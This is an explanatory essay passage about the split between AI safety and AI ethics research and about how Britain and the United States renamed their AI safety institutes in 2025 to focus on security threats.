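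AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly ignore each other. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used an AI model to assess how 3,536 papers treated the other field. About 95 per cent did not engage with it substantially, and only 32 papers were openly hostile. The public quarrel over "doomsday" was therefore much more hostile than most of the research.

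Governments soon had their own reasons to drop the word "safety". Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes around the time of the British summit in November 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Days later Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, which would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He assigned it a similar list of weapons and cyber threats and told it to assess foreign AI.

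The people who had warned about catastrophe unintentionally made this change easier. They had spent years asking governments to test whether models could help people with weapons or hacking, and security officials already knew how to think about both. Discrimination was not a comparable part of a security agency's work. But in March 2025 *Wired* reported that the American institute's new instructions to outside researchers had dropped "AI safety" along with "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", so the ethics researchers had not lost out to AI safety in Washington.

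The new names are a poor guide to the work. When Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the change, he said the institute's work would stay the same. That July, the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on AI alignment, which includes the problem of keeping control of systems more capable than people.
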